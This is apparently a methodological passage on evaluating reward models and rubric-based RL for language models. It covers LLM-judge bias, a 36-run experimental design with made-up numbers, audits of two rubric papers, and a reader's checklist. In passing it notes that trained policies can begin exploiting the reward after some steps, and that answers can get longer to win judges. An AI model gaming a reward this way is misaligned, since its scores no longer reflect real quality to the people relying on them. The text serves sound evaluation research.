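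*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) evaluates judges on their verdicts and on how much they improve other models. Best-of-N selection and revision with a judge's feedback consistently improved responses, but the benefit of beam search, which uses the judge to choose among partial answers, depended on the policy and the subject. The paper concludes that judges need both kinds of evaluation.

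### Grading with or without the training rubric

Written criteria create a special form of circularity. A judge that receives the training rubric rewards the policy for satisfying that rubric, even if the criteria are poor. A judge without the rubric may apply values that the criteria never included. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the same three judges preferred the trained policy with the rubrics and the untrained one without them. The right choice depends on the question:

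| Question | Suitable evaluation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did the policy learn to meet the criteria? | A held-out judge with the same kind of rubric, on new prompts | Faults in the criteria |
| Do the criteria capture the intended goal? | Criteria that other people wrote for the same goal | Gaps that both sets share |
| Do users prefer the new policy? | Users, or a judge without a rubric | Specialized requirements that a general reader doesn't notice |

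*EvoRubrics* (2026) partly covers all three levels. It tests a medical policy on rubrics from the same family as the policy's training data, on rubrics from a separate medical collection, and on MT-Bench's general questions. A policy that improves only on the first test has probably learned the habits of one rubric writer.

Simple measurements outside the rubric, such as response length, can also help. In the *Autorubric* run, the average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while responses became a third shorter, so padding cannot explain the gain. However, the checkpoint was chosen using the same prompts, which may have inflated the gain.

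When a principle intentionally differs from common taste, a judge without the rubric can give a misleading result. For example, a company might want support answers of at most 60 words. Suppose training raises the share of answers within the limit from 20% to 90%, but a general judge that favors detail prefers the new policy in only 40% of comparisons. The reward model has worked as intended, and the low win rate reflects the judge's preference for detail. If the company's customers also prefer the new policy only 40% of the time, the word limit is probably the problem, and a reward model that followed it more faithfully would make the answers worse for them.

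## Putting a design together and auditing a published claim

The score of a trained policy depends on the reward model, the starting policy, luck during the run and the judge. To plan runs that separate these influences, a team can write the score as a sum of effects:

$$Y_{rpsj} = \mu + R_r + P_p + (RP)_{rp} + S_{rps} + J_j + (RJ)_{rj} + \varepsilon_{rpsj}$$

Here $Y_{rpsj}$ is the gain over starting policy $p$ after training it with reward model $r$ and seed $s$, as scored by judge $j$. The terms are:

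- $\mu$, the average gain over all runs and judges.
- $R_r$, how far reward model $r$ lies above or below that average.
- $P_p$, how much more or less policy $p$ gains than the others, whatever the reward model.
- $(RP)_{rp}$, how much better or worse reward model $r$ works with policy $p$ than the first three terms predict. The lineage effect in *RewardBench 2* is an example.
- $S_{rps}$, the luck of a single training run.
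- $J_j$, the leniency of judge $j$ towards all the policies alike.
- $(RJ)_{rj}$, any extra credit that judge $j$ gives to policies trained with reward model $r$, for example because of a shared error.
- $\varepsilon_{rpsj}$, everything else, including noise from the test prompts.

The claim that reward model A is generally better than B concerns $R_A - R_B$. If the claim is only about one particular policy, it also includes the difference between their $(RP)$ terms for that policy. The policy effect $P_p$ and the judge effect $J_j$ cancel out of both comparisons, and more seeds reduce the influence of $S_{rps}$. More runs and prompts don't reduce the interaction between reward model and judge, $(RJ)_{rj}$, which only different judges can reveal. If a study uses one policy, one seed and one judge, the difference it reports between A and B combines $R_A - R_B$ with the differences in the $(RP)$,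 $(RJ)$ and $S$ terms, and no later analysis can separate them.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between leniency and extra credit. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions and graded one another. Qwen2.5-7B gave both itself and Gemini 3 Flash 8.02 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen 5.99 and Gemini 8.68. Leniency alone would raise both scores equally. When one randomly chosen judge did all the grading, it ranked a different model first than the whole panel did in 51% of resamples. Rotating the five judges across answers lowered this to 20% with the same number of judge calls, although rotation cannot remove a bias that all five share.

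Chance variation between runs can also have several sources. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) used eight seeds for each of three independent draws of training data. The seed explained at most 10% of the variation, and most of the rest came from the data draw and from unexplained differences between runs. A team whose claim covers a whole recipe, including how it collects training prompts, should redraw the prompts as well as change the seed for each repeat.

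### A design with 36 runs

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a team uses reward model B and wants to know whether to replace it with A. It also tests four others, C to F. The team trains a Qwen policy and a Llama policy with each reward model, using three seeds each, which makes 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 runs. Six more runs with shuffled scores serve as controls. Every run uses rewards on a common scale and stops at the same KL distance.

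Before training, the team writes down that it will compare A with B on the average score from two held-out judges. Otherwise, the team could wait for the results and pick whichever measure favors the outcome it wants. In one comparison of training methods in *What Broke & Why*, COMBO led on validation accuracy at step 40, while GSPO reached the highest training reward within 100 steps.

The team also needs evidence that both judges are accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges grade 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. The correlation between each judge's ranking and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 (Kendall's tau). Human votes clearly favored one system in 23 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the human result on 22 of them, so requiring both to agree added nothing. GPT-6 Luna reached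 a conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Luna to agree with Haiku raised the accuracy from 7 out of 14 to 7 out of 8, but left 15 pairs without a conclusion.

Without human votes, agreement between Haiku and Flash-Lite would have looked the same as agreement between Haiku and Luna. The team therefore tests its candidate judges on a few hundred human-labelled pairs, using answers from trained policies where possible.

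After training, the average gains in points over three seeds and two judges are:

| Reward model | Qwen policy | Llama policy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| B | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| D | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| E | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| F | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The overall average gain is 5.0 points. A's average is 3.0 points higher, and the Qwen policy's is 0.75 points higher. Adding these gives an expected gain of 8.75 for A with the Qwen policy. The actual gain is 12.0, so the interaction is 3.25, which is larger than A's own effect.

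Suppose the standard deviation between seeds, estimated by pooling all 12 combinations, is 1 point. With 24 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for it is about 0.8 to 1.4 points. Pooling assumes that every combination is equally noisy, which the team should check, since one collapsed run would break the assumption.

A leads B by 6 points with the Qwen policy but trails by 3 with the Llama policy, each with a margin of error of about 1.7. The average is a 1.5-point lead for A, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 2.7. Reporting only that average would favor switching to A and leave out the reversal with Llama. The average lead also depends on which policies the team included. With a second Llama policy that gave the same results as the first, the averages for A and B would tie at 6.7.

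The scores from each judge, together with a program's count of how many more explicit constraints the answers satisfied, add more detail:

| Gain in points | A, Qwen | B, Qwen | A, Llama | B, Llama | A, average | B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Judge 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Constraints satisfied | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

All of A's average lead comes from judge 1. The results for each policy are more robust, because both judges prefer A with Qwen and B with Llama. The program's scores also favor B with Llama but show no difference with Qwen, so A's advantage there must come from either something other than following constraints or a preference that the two judges share. The team could have people compare a sample of the Qwen answers to find out which.

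A fair summary would be:

> The Qwen policy trained with reward model A was 6 points better than the one trained with B (95% interval 4.3 to 7.7). For Llama, the policy trained with B was 3 points better (1.3 to 4.7). Two held-out judges agreed on both results. A's advantage did not appear in constraint following. We do not rank A and B overall, because the order depends on the starting policy.

If the team plans to deploy the Llama policy, it should keep B. With only two policies, it can't tell whether the policy's family, size or earlier training caused the reversal.

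### A cheaper version

If each run takes as much compute as the large GRPO runs described earlier, 36 runs would take about 276,000 A100-hours. The team can halve that by screening the reward models with best-of-N and training with only some of them.

First, each starting policy writes 16 responses to every test prompt. All six reward models score the same responses, and the held-out judges grade the ones each reward model selects. The team then picks three reward models, one from the top, one from the middle and one near the bottom, and trains both policies with each. With three seeds again, this takes 18 runs.

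Taking the top three instead would be risky. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, this would have selected the three Llama-based reward models that barely helped under PPO and discarded every one that worked well in training. The selection should therefore also include different model families and the team's current reward model.

Cutting reward models is better here than cutting seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning outside language models, ran 20 seeds per task and found that three seeds were too few to establish how the methods rank. The average confidence interval shrank by more than half from two seeds to three, and then by almost half from three to five. Dropping the third seed would save a third of the runs but make the results much less precise.

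With 18 runs, the team can still compare the three trained reward models on each policy almost as precisely as before. But it can't say how the other three would do in training, so it can't claim to have found the best of the six. It also can't show that best-of-N predicts training results, because a random ranking of three reward models would be right one time in six, and choosing the three from across the range makes them easier to rank correctly.

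### Auditing *Rubrics on Trial*

Yang and colleagues mainly propose a method for writing rubrics. The method adds a criterion only if, in two tests, an LLM prefers the answer that meets it. The first test compares an answer that meets the criterion with a version edited to violate it. The second compares a strong answer that violates the criterion with a version edited to comply, which helps exclude criteria that a good answer doesn't need.

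The paper proves that comparing the answers that satisfy each of two rubrics ranks the rubrics in the same order as training would. The proof assumes that training produces a policy that satisfies every criterion and otherwise stays as close as possible to its starting point. Real policies fall short of that, and real verifiers make mistakes, so the training runs add evidence that the proof can't provide. Because the runs are a supplementary test, it would be unfair to expect a 36-run design.

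The runs used GRPO on about 2,000 real user queries, making three passes through the data in batches of 128. GPT-4.1-mini supplied the rewards, and GPT-4.1 graded every final test. One test, BiGGen-Bench, has 765 prompts covering 77 tasks, and each prompt has its own rubric and reference answer. The judge grades answers from 1 to 5, and the paper converts the grades to a 0 to 100 scale. The paper does not report error bars, the number of seeds, the KL strength or a rule for choosing the checkpoint.

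The table shows how much the new rubrics improved each policy, and how far they led the best of the four other rubric methods on each measure, in points:

| Measure | Gain, Qwen2.5-3B | Gain, Qwen2.5-7B | Gain, Qwen3-4B | Lead, Qwen2.5-3B | Lead, Qwen2.5-7B | Lead, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 8.5 | 19.3 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 3.9 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
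| Arena-Hard, raw | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| BiGGen-Bench | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

With the 7-billion-parameter policy, the length correction removes about half of the new method's AlpacaEval gain and a larger share of the other methods' gains. The gain from ChaseTail, which refines criteria by comparing strong responses, falls from 18.6 points to 6.7, and the gain from RocketEval, which writes a checklist in one pass, falls from 14.4 to 2.8. This fits the new method's aim of leaving out unnecessary criteria.

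The gains on BiGGen-Bench are smaller. They are 2 to 3 points, which is about a tenth of a point on the original five-point scale, and the average lead over ChaseTail is about a hundredth of a point. The paper also reports gains as percentages of the starting score, so the 9.5-point gain on AlpacaEval becomes 32.5%, and the 2.6-point gain on BiGGen-Bench becomes 3.8%.

Whether the new rubrics beat ChaseTail depends on seed noise, which nobody measured. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the spread between identical runs as the result of changing nothing, and any gain has to stand out from that spread. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the lead over ChaseTail averages 1.4 points across the three policies. If each figure comes from one run and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.7 points, as in the GRPO runs of *QLPO* with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the lead is 2.4 standard errors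 and probably real. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the lead is 1.7 standard errors, and if it is 2 points, only 0.9. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents trained Qwen3-4B-Base, most standard deviations over three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, and one reached 6.9. These noise estimates come from other tasks and leave out the noise from the test prompts.

The comparison with the simplest method, which asks a model for a rubric in one prompt, is better supported. The new rubrics did better on all 15 combinations of policy and measure, and their average lead on length-controlled AlpacaEval was 3.4 points. That lead would still be about 2 standard errors if the seed noise were 2 points.

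The evaluation also included HealthBench-Hard, whose physician-written criteria played no part in training. Training with the new rubrics gave all three policies their highest average scores, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. Most of the improvement over the starting policies came from more complete answers and better communication. Completeness rose by 3.3 to 5.4 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 1.4. The scoring sets negative scores to zero, so an answer with several harmful errors can score the same as one that earns no points.

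The runs were also short, with about 47 updates from three passes over 2,000 queries in batches of 128. In the CHERRL experiments, policies took at least 68 steps to begin exploiting the reward. Batch sizes differ between the studies, but a run of 47 updates is unlikely to show how the rubrics would hold up under long training.

### A second paper with almost the same protocol

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method by the same lead author. One LLM writes bad answers that still satisfy the current rubric, and another revises the rubric to catch them. The training test uses the same three policies, the same two GPT models, the same main benchmarks and about as many queries. The paper does state a KL strength of 0.001, the learning rate and the sampling settings, but it reports no seeds or error bars either.

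The paper concludes that RubricArmor's policies improved by doing the task properly instead of writing longer answers. That is plausible for the 3-billion-parameter policy, where the AlpacaEval gain is 8.7 points with or without the length correction. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the correction reduces the gain from 11.9 points to 4.7, so longer answers account for about 60% of the uncorrected gain. The HealthBench-Hard accuracy gains of 0.4, 2.4 and 3.2 points support the claim better than the win rates do.

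Both papers tested the same untrained policies and four of the same rubric methods, so a reader can check one against the other. Even the untrained policies' scores differ between the papers, by 0.6 points on average and by up to 1.7. For the four shared rubric methods, the average difference is 1.7 points and the largest is 6.4. On average, the new method in *Rubrics on Trial* leads the best alternative by 0.9 points and RubricArmor leads by 0.7, both less than the 1.7-point average difference between the papers.

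DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics for one paper and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote them for the other, so seed noise isn't the only cause of these differences. Still, results for a single policy are unstable. On length-controlled AlpacaEval with Qwen3-4B, RocketEval ranked first among the four shared methods in one paper and last in the other.

Averaging over the three policies gives a much more consistent result:

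| Rubrics | *Rubrics on Trial*: static accuracy | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | BiGGen-Bench | RubricArmor: static accuracy | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | BiGGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 71.1 | 30.9 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 30.1 | 69.8 |
| TICK (checklist) | 71.6 | 30.2 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 29.5 | 70.3 |
| RocketEval | 73.3 | 31.4 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 30.4 | 70.4 |
| ChaseTail | 76.0 | 33.0 | 72.2 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 71.3 |
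| The paper's own method | 79.2 | 34.4 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 33.5 | 72.0 |

In both papers, static accuracy and BiGGen-Bench rank the five methods in the same order. Two rankings of five methods would match by chance once in 120 times. On AlpacaEval, only the two weakest methods change places. Both papers conclude that better rubrics lead to better policies. Within this recipe, their combined results support that conclusion well for rubric methods that differ this much.

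The same data don't establish which of the two new methods is better, or that either is the best choice for a particular policy. RubricArmor's policy has the higher length-controlled score with Qwen2.5-3B, and the other method's policies do with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, but the runs used different rubric writers. All the policies are Qwen models, so the order might not hold for Llama or OLMo. The link between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini could also have enlarged the gains.

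Much of this would be easy to fix. If the authors saved the responses, a judge from another developer could grade them without any new training. Training three seeds per policy for both the new method and ChaseTail would take 18 short runs. If the seed noise is about 1 point, those runs would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of 1.4 points.

### Questions for a reader

| Question | Symptom of a problem |
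|---|---|
| How many runs stand behind each score? | Scores to two decimal places without error bars, and leads of a point or less |
| Does the lead hold for each starting policy? | Only an average, or several policies from one model family |
| How much would a plain or random reward have achieved? | No such control, or one that achieves most of the gain |
| Did the answers mainly get longer? | The raw win rate rises much more than the length-controlled one |
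| Did the answers become more correct? | Completeness rises while accuracy barely moves |
| What does the final judge share with the reward model? | Both come from one developer, and no second judge or human vote checks the result |
| Who chose the checkpoint, and how? | The paper reports the best score of each run, or gives no rule |
| Was the run long enough to expose faults in the reward? | Fewer than 100 updates, and no scores from along the way |
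| How large is the gain in points? | Only percentages of a low starting score |
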